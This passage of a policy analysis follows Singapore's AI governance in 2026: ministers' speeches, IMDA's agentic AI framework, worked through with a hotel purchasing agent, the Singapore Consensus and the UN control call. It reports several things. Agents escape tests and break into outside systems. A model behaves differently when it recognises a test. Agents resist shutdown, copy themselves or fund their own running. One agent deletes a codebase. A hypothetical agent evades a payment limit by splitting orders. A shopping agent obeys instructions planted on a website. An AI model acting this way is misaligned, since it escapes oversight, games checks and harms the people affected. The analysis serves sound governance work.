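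The economic case came up again at a Singapore Press Club dialogue on 8 June, where Wong described Singapore as a place to test, refine and scale up AI applications in real conditions, according to The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026). Tabla's *AI can improve productivity, be 'game changer' in cities like S'pore* reported that he thought AI could be a "game changer" for a city short of workers, and saw it as positive overall despite the risks to jobs and security. The Star's *Singapore must become more cohesive as global outlook remains uncertain* (2026) added that he considered AI's effect on the job market uncertain, a weaker claim than his February promise that there would be no jobless growth.

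A labour shortage makes automation easier to accept, but it does not affect every occupation. For example, a country can be short of bus drivers while having more junior accountants than it needs.

Teo told the Global Dialogue for AI Governance, a United Nations meeting in Geneva, on 7 July that many countries now had some experience of promoting AI. She said Singapore had learned to begin with building blocks such as reliable infrastructure and access to good data (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*).

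### August 2026: an agent that broke out of its test

At the National Day Rally on 23 August, Wong said AI had moved "even faster than many expected" in a year. His remarks on AI in *National Day Rally 2026* (Wong, 2026) were still mostly about its uses, from breast-cancer screening to a family events business that left its marketing to AI agents. He then described how an agent that OpenAI had been testing and training had got out of its test environment, reached the internet and, without being told to, broken into another company's systems.

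He called such developments "unsettling". He said that agents would do more with less supervision, and that the consequences could be very serious when things went wrong. In December 2023 he had predicted that machines would make independent decisions, but he had not named any harm particular to such machines. Now he had a real case in which a system's independence was the problem, so he did not need to rely on a forecast of AGI.

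He promised to anticipate the risks, put safeguards in place and "always ensure that people remain in control". He was much more specific about social media in the same speech. Platforms would have to check users' ages properly, and if their safeguards for teenagers remained inadequate, the government might raise the minimum age above 13. He announced no comparable legal duty for the developers of AI agents.

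Wong's most concrete promise about jobs was to taxi and private-hire drivers. Singapore was trying out self-driving vehicles in Punggol, a district in the north-east, and two-thirds of its taxi drivers were 60 or over. He said the government would not let adoption "run ahead of our ability to retrain and support affected drivers". The government can keep this promise because it decides which vehicles may use public roads, but it has no similar way to slow down an accounting firm that buys an AI subscription and soon needs fewer trainees.

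### The statements compared, and the missing date

The table puts the four questions about capability, date, harm and commitment to the main statements.

| Occasion | Capability predicted | Date | Harm named | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo, technology summit, May 2025 | None specified | None | Abuse of AI, excessive risk-taking | Updated testing framework, safety research |
| Wong, policy dialogue, July 2025 | None specified; AI compared with computers and the internet | None | Job losses | Pace adoption with unions and employers |
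| Wong, National Day Rally, August 2025 | AI will improve and may replace entire jobs | None | Job losses, students' over-reliance on AI | Wider training support, local job matching |
| MDDI, answer on sentient AI, February 2026 | None | None | None specified | Existing security controls and human oversight |
| Wong, Budget speech, February 2026 | AI that writes its own code and improves; some work stays beyond machines | The first is starting now | Job losses, misinformation, bias | National council, tax deductions, training |
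| Wong, May Day Rally, May 2026 | Agents will reshape entire industries | None | Job losses | Jobs council, merged skills agency |
| Teo, technology summit, May 2026 | None specified | None | Agents, cyber-attacks, lost trust, unequal benefits | Help for 10,000 companies, revised guidance |
| Wong, National Day Rally, August 2026 | Agents will do more with less supervision | None | Agents acting against their developers' wishes, job losses | Slower adoption of self-driving vehicles if drivers need it; unspecified AI safeguards |

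Neither Wong nor Teo used the term AGI or gave a date for it in any of the statements described here. At the 2025 rally, Wong said that quantum computing might produce breakthroughs in 10 or 20 years, but he said only that AI would "get better over time".

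## January to August 2026: rules for AI agents and a second research consensus

Singapore issued guidance on AI agents seven months before Wong told the National Day Rally in August 2026 about an agent that had escaped its test environment. Teo launched the guidance, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that want to deploy agents responsibly. It covers organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them. Following it is voluntary, but an organisation remains legally accountable for what its agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

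### A purchasing agent under the framework

Suppose a hotel group wants an AI agent to buy its food, linen and cleaning supplies. Under IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the managers would begin by working out what could go wrong. The agent might order the wrong goods, pay without permission, favour some suppliers unfairly, reveal one supplier's prices to another, or swamp a supplier's website with requests. The risk depends on the range of actions the agent can take, whether anyone can reverse them, and how much the agent decides for itself. For example, a buyer can delete a bad order while it is still a draft, but may be unable to recover S$40,000 the agent has paid to a fraudster.

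IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space, which is what it is allowed to do, and its autonomy, which is how freely it decides when and how to act. The action-space depends mainly on the agent's tools. The hotel's agent might work only in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect other systems. With more tools, it could read or change the stock database, or place orders on suppliers' websites. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people supervise it. An agent that reorders soap from one supplier whenever stocks fall below 500 bars has far less autonomy than one that has to keep 20 hotels supplied as cheaply as possible.

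The managers can limit both before they switch the agent on. They might let it read stock records and prepare orders but give it no access to payroll or guests' details. IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own identity, with access controls, so that people can trace what it did and limit what it can do.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. The table applies them to the hotel, with an invented payment limit of S$5,000.

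| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Suggests orders | Direct and approve every step |
| Agent and human collaborate | Compares suppliers and prepares orders | Approve significant steps, such as every payment, and take over whenever they like |
| Agent operates, human approves | Orders and pays for routine supplies | Approve only critical steps, such as payments above S$5,000, and deal with failures |
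| Agent operates, human observes | Runs purchasing by itself | Check the records afterwards |

IMDA wants a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, but it accepts that nobody can continuously watch every agent in a large organisation. If the hotel's agent places 300 orders a day and a buyer spends 40 seconds on each, she will need 200 minutes and will probably start approving orders unread. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. If she reviews only orders above S$5,000, and there are six a day, she can spend ten minutes on each and finish in an hour. IMDA also recommends regular audits of the human approvals. For example, the hotel could insert a fake order once a month and see whether she catches it.

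An agent told to get supplies quickly might get around a payment limit by splitting an S$18,000 order into four orders of S$4,500, none of which needs approval. The managers could prevent this by also limiting the total the agent can pay each supplier in a week.

The purchasing director who set the agent's limits, the vendor who sold it and the buyer who approved the payment could all blame each other if the agent paid a fraudster. IMDA therefore tells organisations to clearly define everyone's responsibilities, including outside vendors'. Before deployment, the hotel should test whether the agent completes its tasks accurately, follows company policy and uses its tools correctly. It should then introduce the agent gradually, perhaps in one hotel first, and keep monitoring it. Employees should know what the agent can do, which data it can see and what they themselves are responsible for.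 IMDA also suggests training that preserves employees' own skills, because staff will have to negotiate with suppliers when the agent is off.

Most of these duties grow with the agent's autonomy and the harm it could do. An agent that only suggests orders needs some testing and a buyer who understands it. Once the agent can pay, the hotel also needs spending limits, approval points, audits of the approvals and close monitoring. MDDI (2026) likewise told parliament on 5 August that controls should be proportionate to a system's risks and level of autonomy.

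None of the duties depends on AI becoming as intelligent as a person, but an agent's abilities still matter. IMDA considers automation bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable, presumably because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Limits on an agent's powers also work only if the agent cannot get around them. These limits are hard even to define for a "computer use agent", which operates a browser and desktop as a person would. A hotel that gives such an agent a logged-in laptop allows it to do almost anything an employee could do with that laptop.

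IMDA's framework is for organisations that deploy agents, but OpenAI was still testing and training the agent Wong described in August. Organisations deploying agents in Singapore could therefore have followed all of IMDA's advice without making that incident less likely.

IMDA updated the framework on 20 May, after four months. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version has more advice on automation bias, third-party agents and systems with several agents. In a system with several agents, a small error can grow as other agents act on it. If a stock-keeping agent invents an inventory figure, a purchasing agent may order 10,000 unnecessary towels and a third agent may pay for them.

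More than 60 companies gave feedback on the update, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The update includes case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google. A lawyer at Rajah & Tann contributed some of the additions, and the firm says in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* that the examples should help other organisations apply the recommendations. The case studies make the advice more practical, but companies that volunteer as examples are likely to be more careful than most.

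### What would persuade the government to legislate

In its May 2026 update to the National AI Strategy, the government promised to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". The MP Alex Yeo asked which risk factors or thresholds would justify regulating a high-risk use of AI. He also asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as employment decisions.

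In its answer of 7 July, MDDI (2026) said that the need for regulation depends on how a technology is deployed, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. It named no threshold, whether for an AI system's ability, the size of a loss or the number of people affected, and did not say whether it would make human oversight compulsory.

Most of the answer was about laws that already cover AI. Employers that use AI tools will have to comply with the Workplace Fairness Act when it takes effect, and the police can disrupt AI-enabled scams under the Online Criminal Harms Act. The ministry's example of a new law was the ban on deepfakes of election candidates.

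The ministry also mentioned guidelines for particular industries. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, had consulted on AI risk management in finance, and the health ministry had updated its guidelines on AI in healthcare. MDDI said that such guidelines might not require compliance at first, but would give regulators useful feedback for future policies. Regulators can thus find out which parts of a guideline are unworkable before making them binding.

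MDDI promised timely action if existing measures were inadequate "and a suitable response can be designed". The second condition could delay action on the gravest risks, because scientists often understand those least. But some useful duties do not depend on better science. For example, a company can report that its agent broke into another company's network even if it does not yet know how to prevent such break-ins.

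On 5 August another MP, Cai Yinzhou, asked what standard of care applied to organisations whose agents act without human review of individual decisions, and whether the ministry would make requirements mandatory when the consequences could be serious. MDDI described the agent framework's advice on accountability. On mandatory rules, it referred him to the July answer, which had neither promised them nor ruled them out.

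Between the two answers, Teo gave a fuller reason for caution at an IBM event on 21 July (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at IBM Think on Tour Singapore*). She said that people had designed fire, building and aircraft safety around the mistakes that humans make. Agents might make different mistakes, she said, and it would be "quite a long time" before anyone fully understood them. She wanted to learn from companies' experience and to design tests before agents went fully into production.

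This is a good argument against writing detailed rules for agents now. It is also an argument for deploying them slowly, yet Teo spent much of the same conversation describing programmes to speed up AI adoption. The two aims are compatible if companies start with small, reversible tasks, as IMDA advises, but conflict if a company gives an agent broad powers because its competitors have.

### Mythos and the question of a specific response

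Anthropic's Mythos model raised the question of whether a single capability could require its own response. Mythos can find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's makers do not know about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Defenders can use such a model to repair software, but attackers can also use it to break in.

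Louis Chua, the opposition MP who had asked about the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, asked whether the government had access to Mythos and whether it knew of any Singapore banks that did. He also asked whether the government could assess the model's abilities, whether it had done so, and whether it planned to work with AI companies to patch important services. The Workers' Party's *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions* (2026) reproduces Teo's answer of 6 May, which referred him to a reply given in parliament the day before. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in her ministry, had spoken on 5 May about AI-enabled cyber risks and countermeasures.

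Three months later, after reports that OpenAI models had autonomously carried out cyber-attacks, the MP Lee Hui Ying asked how the government was assessing the growing threat. MDDI (2026) also referred her to Tan's reply of 5 May. The ministry therefore seems to have treated Mythos and the OpenAI incident as examples of the same problem. Neither written answer links a specific countermeasure to Mythos, so the answers provide little evidence that its abilities forced any particular response.

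It makes some sense to respond to a dangerous flaw in the same way whether an AI model or a person discovered it, because a bank has to fix it either way. But the attacker's ability can change how fast the bank has to act. A 30-day deadline for installing security updates may be tolerable if attackers usually need 60 days to exploit a new flaw, but it becomes dangerous if AI cuts that to five days. A regulator that looks only at how banks use AI could miss this, because the bank may not be using any.

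### The second international conference

Singapore held the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 18 and 19 May, less than two weeks after Teo's answer on Mythos. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, up from 11 countries in 2025. The steering committee grew from eight members to 14, five of whom worked at organisations based in Beijing or Shanghai. The new members included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, and Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, who had helped write the first edition.

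The 2025 contributors included people from several Chinese universities and research institutes, but none from China's large technology companies. In 2026, people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed alongside people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As before, they contributed as individuals. The 2026 group also included people from India's electronics and IT ministry and the UN Development Programme, which partly answers the complaint that the first group was too narrow. The contributors acknowledged that they still represented only some parts of the world and had drafted the report in English. They also cited an outside estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI.

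Teo's speech was mostly about harms people were already experiencing. According to Indiplomacy, she mentioned increasingly convincing scams, cyber-attacks that are easier to carry out and harder to detect, workers' anxiety about their careers, and dependence on systems controlled by a few companies and countries. She said teachers, psychologists, parents and business leaders, as well as engineers, should help make AI safe. She also urged developers to make advanced systems controllable. Indiplomacy's account doesn't mention AGI or any forecast of how capable AI will become.

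### What changed in the research agenda

The second edition of the Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, was more specific about the future than Teo was. It kept the three original areas of research and added a fourth on resilience.

| Area | Added or expanded in 2026 | Dropped, or no longer under its own heading |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Models that recognise when they are being tested; ways to estimate a model's worst behaviour | The science of measurement; a passage on how much experts disagree about loss of control |
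| Development | Open-weight models, AI agents and groups of agents | Precise editing of models; deliberately flawed models for checking safety methods |
| Control | Hardware that can prove what a computer is running | AGI and superintelligence as a heading; separate passages on off-switches, containment and systems that accept correction |
| Societal resilience | Incident response, institutions for agents, and monitoring of how developers use AI internally | Nothing of substance, since it had only a paragraph in 2025 |

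Some subjects that lost their headings are still covered. Measurement problems, for example, still come up throughout the first area, and off-switches appear in a separate companion report on agents.

The most important addition on testing is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model followed its developers' intentions. This is a problem for IMDA's framework too. If the hotel's purchasing agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, its score before deployment does little to predict what it will do with real money, and the hotel has to rely more on limits and monitoring.

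*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also has a separate section on agents. It notes that an agent is often more likely to comply with a harmful request than the same language model used as a chatbot. A company therefore cannot assume that an agent is safe because its model passed its tests. The section also describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. For systems with many agents, it calls for research on how one agent can safely delegate work to another, and on how to prevent agents from colluding or passing errors along.

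The new section on open-weight models responds to how quickly those models have improved. By common benchmarks, they were three to 12 months behind the best closed models. Most of their safeguards are easy to remove, so the contributors saw more promise in filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment, a model trained without text related to biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that knowledge as models safeguarded after training. The contributors caution that nobody knows which other abilities filtering works for.

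#### Loss of control without AGI

The 2026 edition unexpectedly dropped AGI from its discussion of loss of control. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gave AGI as an example of a system that might escape human control and had a heading on the "AGI and ASI control problem". The 2026 edition removed the example and changed the heading to "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems". Of the five places where AGI appeared in the 2025 main text, only the glossary and the diagram of autonomy, generality and intelligence remain.

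The contributors were at least as worried as before. They still judged that current systems were not capable enough to cause a real loss of control, but they described more ways it could happen. A system might work against its supervisors, people might deliberately release a highly autonomous agent, or institutions might gradually hand over so much influence that people could no longer take it back. Some agents already earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. The contributors said there were credible fears that such systems might soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

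Much of the evidence comes from experiments on separate abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer or resist a shutdown. The researchers cautioned that these results do not show that today's systems can cause a full loss of control. That would require several abilities together, so evidence of one is a reason to monitor a system but does not prove that it could escape control. The experiments do let researchers measure progress towards a danger they could previously only speculate about.

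The contributors gave no reason for using the term AGI less. A simple explanation is that researchers had more to measure, and a laboratory can test whether a model resists shutdown without deciding whether it counts as an AGI. Officials may instead have preferred less speculative language, and IMDA had people on both the steering committee and the writing team, but there is no evidence that they asked for the change.

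The 2025 edition made no forecast of its own. The 2026 edition reported a broad expectation among scientists that cyber abilities like those of Mythos would spread and cause disruption "within months". It also said that a major AI-enabled biological attack might be possible within months or years. Both statements give a capability, a rough date and a harm, which neither Wong nor Teo had done together. Because the statements concern particular abilities, a government could act on them without taking a position on AGI.

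One concern, closer to the usual arguments about near-term AGI, is that developers now use their best models throughout their own companies, including to build the next models and to check whether those are safe. The contributors want researchers to measure how much of AI research is automated and to assess how plausible and imminent an unmanageable "intelligence explosion" is. In such an explosion, AI would improve AI so fast that society could not keep up. They also want secure ways for outside authorities to learn about internal uses of AI that cross regulatory thresholds. Singapore's agent framework has no equivalent, and few of the relevant companies do this work in Singapore.

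#### Priorities, but still not a ranking

The second edition partly answers the criticism that the first did not set priorities. It calls three subjects critical in light of the past year: misuse, open-weight models, and systems that resist or undermine oversight. A note for policymakers lists the most urgent research in seven fields, including cyber-attacks, child safety, mental health and agents in the economy.

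But those lists contain more than 30 priorities, and the contributors did not rank the seven fields or estimate costs, and admitted that they disagreed about how to prioritise. A research minister with S$20 million to spend would learn from the lists that tests of offensive cyber ability and studies of biological weapons risk are both urgent, but not how to divide the money.

The seven lists are still more useful than a single long one because they separate problems that need science from problems that need action. On child sexual abuse images, the contributors say the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacles are getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards hard to remove. A binding rule for companies would help more there than further research.

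They make a similar point about AI as a whole, writing that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents but that market incentives alone did not lead companies to use them. They therefore call for stronger incentives, accountability and reporting by frontier developers. In 2025 they called technical solutions necessary but not sufficient, and they now write that such solutions would be "far from sufficient" and need robust policies alongside them.

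This is awkward for a government that relies on voluntary guidance. Teo justifies waiting by saying that the science is immature, and on agents the contributors largely agree with her. Her argument is much weaker where the science is ready and companies still do not apply it. Singapore could reply that existing laws cover many of these harms, as MDDI did in July, and that most of the developers responsible are abroad.

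### Ten principles for agents

The contributors added a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It sets out ten principles and shows how governments and companies already apply them. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the powers it needs for its current task. The hotel's purchasing agent might have permission to pay one supplier for one order and lose it when the order is complete. IMDA's framework also recommends least privilege, but the companion report is more specific about who should do what. The agent's developer should limit permissions to the task, the hotel should decide which actions need fresh approval, and the cloud company should provide an isolated place for the agent to run.

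Other principles would help after a mistake. Traceable identity would show which agent placed an order and on whose authority, and auditability would let investigators work out why it did so. Interruptibility requires an off-switch that the agent cannot disable and, where possible, a way to undo important actions. The companion report recommends separate switches for a task, a session and the whole system, so that the hotel could cancel a suspicious order without stopping deliveries to every kitchen.

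Companies already use many of these practices. OpenAI's coding agent runs in an isolated environment with no network access by default. Anthropic argues that an agent needs limits on both the files it can change and the networks it can reach, because without one limit it could get around the other. Huawei Cloud warns that an agent running directly on a company's computer could give an attacker full control of that computer.

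The principles also have support from rival governments. Chinese and American bodies have both recommended limiting agents' permissions, and both countries are working on standards for agents' identities. Alibaba and the American companies Cisco and Okta have jointly written a framework for authorising agents' actions. This is better evidence of agreement than a shared list of research topics, since these companies are putting the ideas into products. But agreement is also easier on this subject, because every company wants to stop a customer's agent from taking money from the wrong account, whereas limits on how powerful a model may become would cost some of them a lot of money.

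The contributors describe their findings as exploratory. Practices for groups of interacting agents are much less mature than those for a single agent, and agents' behaviour in use is hard to predict from earlier tests.

### What the priorities led to

Singapore's AI Safety Institute and its Korean counterpart also tested agents on 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer service and office work, to check whether they could finish without leaking data. They found that an agent may complete its task successfully and still mishandle data, according to the institute's web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The hotel's agent, for example, could order the right towels at the best price but send one supplier's confidential quote to another. A test that checked only the order would miss the leak. Twelve tasks are enough to reveal this weakness in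 testing, but too few to show how often it would cause trouble in ordinary offices.

In the institute's 2026 red-teaming challenge, participants from 14 countries across Asia and the Pacific tried to make AI applications leak data in English and in regional languages. The applications behaved inconsistently, and their protections were inadequate across languages. A company that tests its customer-service agent only in English could therefore miss a leak that a customer triggers in Thai or Tamil. The exercise suits Singapore because its neighbours use many languages that frontier laboratories are less likely to test thoroughly.

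Both exercises fit the Consensus's priorities, but the Consensus did not necessarily cause them. Singapore had already run a multilingual red-teaming exercise across the region before the first edition, and its AI Safety Institute was already testing models with other countries' institutes. The first edition may have helped the organisers choose data leakage or agents as a subject, but no available evidence shows that it did.

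The agent framework's influence on the conference's companion report is clearer than any influence in the other direction. IMDA published the framework, a successor to its 2020 one, four months before the second conference, and the companion report then cited it as an example of good practice. This put Singapore's guidance alongside American, Chinese and European rules in a document written by scientists from 13 countries. For a small country that wants to influence international standards, this may be one of the more valuable results of hosting the conference.

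The first edition led directly to the second edition and its companion report, and to any funding that followed from the offers Teo mentioned in May. In July the contributors still wrote only that they hoped the Consensus would inform research funding. They also wrote that revenue from frontier models had risen by more than 400% in a year, and that investment in AI capabilities was still outpacing efforts on safety.

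## September to December 2026: Singapore calls for human control and a UN convention

The agent that Wong described at the National Day Rally in August was one of several to escape. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had got out of a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. In August, Meta said that one of its models had accidentally gained internet access and exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Lee (2026) reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in September in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

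Testing is supposed to reveal dangerous behaviour before it can hurt anybody, but here the tests themselves led to the break-ins.

On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database in June. A week later the research firm Transluce said that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, according to *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026).

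By then the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay called *We Must Pace The Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly. He thought that within six to 12 months AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry, warning that his two former employers were "gambling with our lives".

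Amodei specified a capability, a date and a harm in his forecast, and he asked for a slowdown. That is an unusual way to promote a product, though it could still help the leading companies if the same limits held back their competitors.

### Aviation rules "in time to come"

Teo joined the debate on 17 September with a LinkedIn post comparing AI to civil aviation. Thousands of standards and regulations cover the building and servicing of aircraft and the running of airports and airspace. Without them, she argued, passengers and crew would not board, and the industry would never have grown. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote. She added that the hard and practical work had to begin now, and that safeguards for advanced AI needed more research and testing.

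The comparison extends her 2023 argument about brakes and seatbelts, but aviation is a more demanding example. Airlines must follow the rules, and a manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before a new type of airliner carries passengers. The regulator can also ground it later. An equivalent system for AI would let a government keep a model off the market.

Teo could want aviation-style rules without contradicting Wong, who rejected proof-of-safety licensing in December 2023. The two approaches sound similar, but aviation regulators ask for evidence on specific points, such as whether a twin-engined airliner can complete a take-off after one engine fails, rather than proof that an aircraft will never crash. Nobody has yet agreed on the equivalent points for an AI agent.

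Wong had also used the phrase "in time to come" in 2023, when he spoke of machines with human-level cognitive abilities without giving a date. Teo set no deadline for the rules either. She listed Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, AI Safety Institute and model governance frameworks, which Lee describes as reference guides, but none of these gives anyone the power to stop a release.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

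Four days later Wong signed a statement that went further. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had organised it alongside the UN General Assembly in New York. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It makes three demands:

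1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment. Independent evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
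3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Turkey and Bahrain. The statement stayed open for others to join. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most of the signatories were therefore asking for control over models that foreign companies build.

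The demands are weaker than they appear. The demand for "mandatory" testing is addressed to companies, and the signatories did not promise to pass a law requiring it or say what should happen to a model that fails. Crossing a capability threshold would trigger a meeting of states but place no duty on the developer, and the signatories did not suggest where to set the thresholds. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the Call as asking for binding international oversight, but the Call asks UN members only to "explore" an institution.

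Still, Prime Minister Wong had not endorsed anything like it before. In July, when an MP asked which thresholds would justify regulation, MDDI named none. Two months later, Wong endorsed the idea that governments should act when AI reaches a particular level of ability.

In a social media post on 22 September, Wong explained why he had signed. He wrote that AI held tremendous promise, "but it must always remain under human control and oversight". He said safeguards would need international cooperation because the risks crossed borders, and he wanted to find practical ways to "bring more countries along". AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) reports no new domestic measure in the post. The sentence about human control closely follows what he had said at the National Day Rally a month earlier.

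Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, told a business forum on 24 September that countries should agree on when additional safeguards begin to apply, especially once tests show that a system has crossed an important capability threshold. His examples were controls on access to dangerous abilities, limits on the tools a model can use, monitoring, and making sure operators can intervene. He also wanted more consistent tests of whether models could help with advanced cyber operations or biological research.

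Lee (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that Tan did not think every country had to regulate AI in the same way. Suppose three countries agree that a model needs extra protection once it can find and exploit an unknown software flaw by itself. One might make the protection a condition of sale, another might require it in government purchasing contracts, and the third might only publish advice. They would share a threshold, but a developer could ignore it in the third country.

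### What a framework convention would do

Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, asked at an Asia Society event in New York on 25 September whether the world needed a UN convention on AI. In Singapore's national statement to the General Assembly the next day, he said that countries should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He was suggesting an option, as the Call's signatories had done with an institution, though newspapers called it a proposal.

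A framework convention is a treaty that countries build in stages. They first agree on the problem, some general principles, and institutions for making later decisions, usually including a regular conference of members and a permanent secretariat. They set the more demanding obligations later, in separate agreements called protocols, which each country can choose whether to join. For example, the UN climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them for industrialised countries and took effect in 2005.

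An AI convention might begin with a principle that people must be able to stop an AI system, and a duty to tell other members about serious accidents. A later protocol could require developers to test whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon. A government that disliked compulsory testing could join the convention and stay out of the protocol. This would make the convention easier to agree on, but would let members avoid the most important requirements.

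The climate treaties took 13 years to get from general principles to binding limits in force. If Amodei is right about the next six to 12 months, an AI treaty on that timetable would arrive far too late. Negotiators can move faster, as they did on the ozone layer, where countries agreed a framework convention in 1985 and a protocol with actual cuts two years later. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and nobody has a safer system that can do the same work as a frontier model.

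Balakrishnan also suggested that AI might need a new institution to set common technical standards, and gave the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples. The ITU coordinates standards so that different countries' networks can connect. The IAEA also sets standards, but it sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI body like the ITU could tell laboratories how to measure a model's hacking ability. One like the IAEA could check whether they had done so honestly, which would require much more access. Inspectors could not track models the way they track uranium, by weighing it, because a laboratory can copy a model and still have the original.

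He told the Assembly that the risks came from loss of control over autonomous systems, from rogue actors who might build weapons of mass destruction, and from political and economic disruption. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems could do. At the Asia Society he said more bluntly that anybody who claimed absolute control of an AI's kill switch was fooling people, and that loss of control was "a very real risk", though he added that he was no "doomsdayer". Ministers had mentioned loss of control many times since 2023, but usually as one item in a list of concerns.

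### Why Balakrishnan rejected a halt

Balakrishnan did not conclude that developers should stop. At the UN he said it was "too late to call for a halt", given the superpowers' rivalry and the money companies could make. At the Asia Society he said he did not believe in halting AI development or even in "just putting the brakes on AI", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

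The reason he gave at the UN is about what is possible, so it would no longer apply if Washington and Beijing agreed to pause together. Such an agreement would not resolve his point at the Asia Society, which was about what is desirable.

Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, compared AI with a fast car, which needs a powerful engine but also good brakes, seat belts and shared traffic rules. Under a testing regime, braking would mean holding back a model that failed until its developer had fixed it. This is much narrower than a general halt, and his demands for testing before deployment and for ways to intervene make little sense without it. On the overall pace of development, though, he asked for less restraint than the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had two weeks earlier.

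### Layers of defence and requests to companies

In social media posts on 2 October, Teo turned to what Singapore could do for itself. "No single safeguard will be enough," she wrote. She wanted stronger cyber defences, clear limits on what AI can do, appropriate human oversight, and the ability to test and monitor systems as they change. This is defence in depth, the principle behind the Singapore Consensus.

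She reasoned that frontier companies have important safeguards against misuse, but a criminal can avoid them by downloading an openly available model and running it where nobody is watching. Singapore therefore had "no better alternative" than to strengthen its own defences. The Cyber Security Agency had issued guidelines on fixing software flaws and monitoring networks for unusual behaviour, and was encouraging organisations to use AI to find flaws before attackers did. These precautions help against both criminals and an escaped test agent, since either would need a way into a system.

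For agents that organisations deploy themselves, Teo pointed to January's voluntary agent framework. She gave the example of a shopping agent that reads malicious instructions on a website and buys something its owner never wanted. She wrote that safeguards should be stronger for actions with a bigger potential impact, which is the familiar use-based approach.

Teo also wrote in the posts that testing powerful models provides the evidence for deciding what limits to set for AI systems, "regardless of how they are deployed". Such a limit would be a capability threshold and would cover the developers whom the agent framework leaves out, but she did not propose one.

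At Singapore International Cyber Week, K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, and ministers from other countries met representatives of major AI companies. On 13 October he said the ministers had asked the companies for full and immediate transparency after the Australian breach. He said governments needed details in real time from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon (Chee, 2026, *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*). The governments also wanted early warning of future threats (AsiaOne, 2026, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*).

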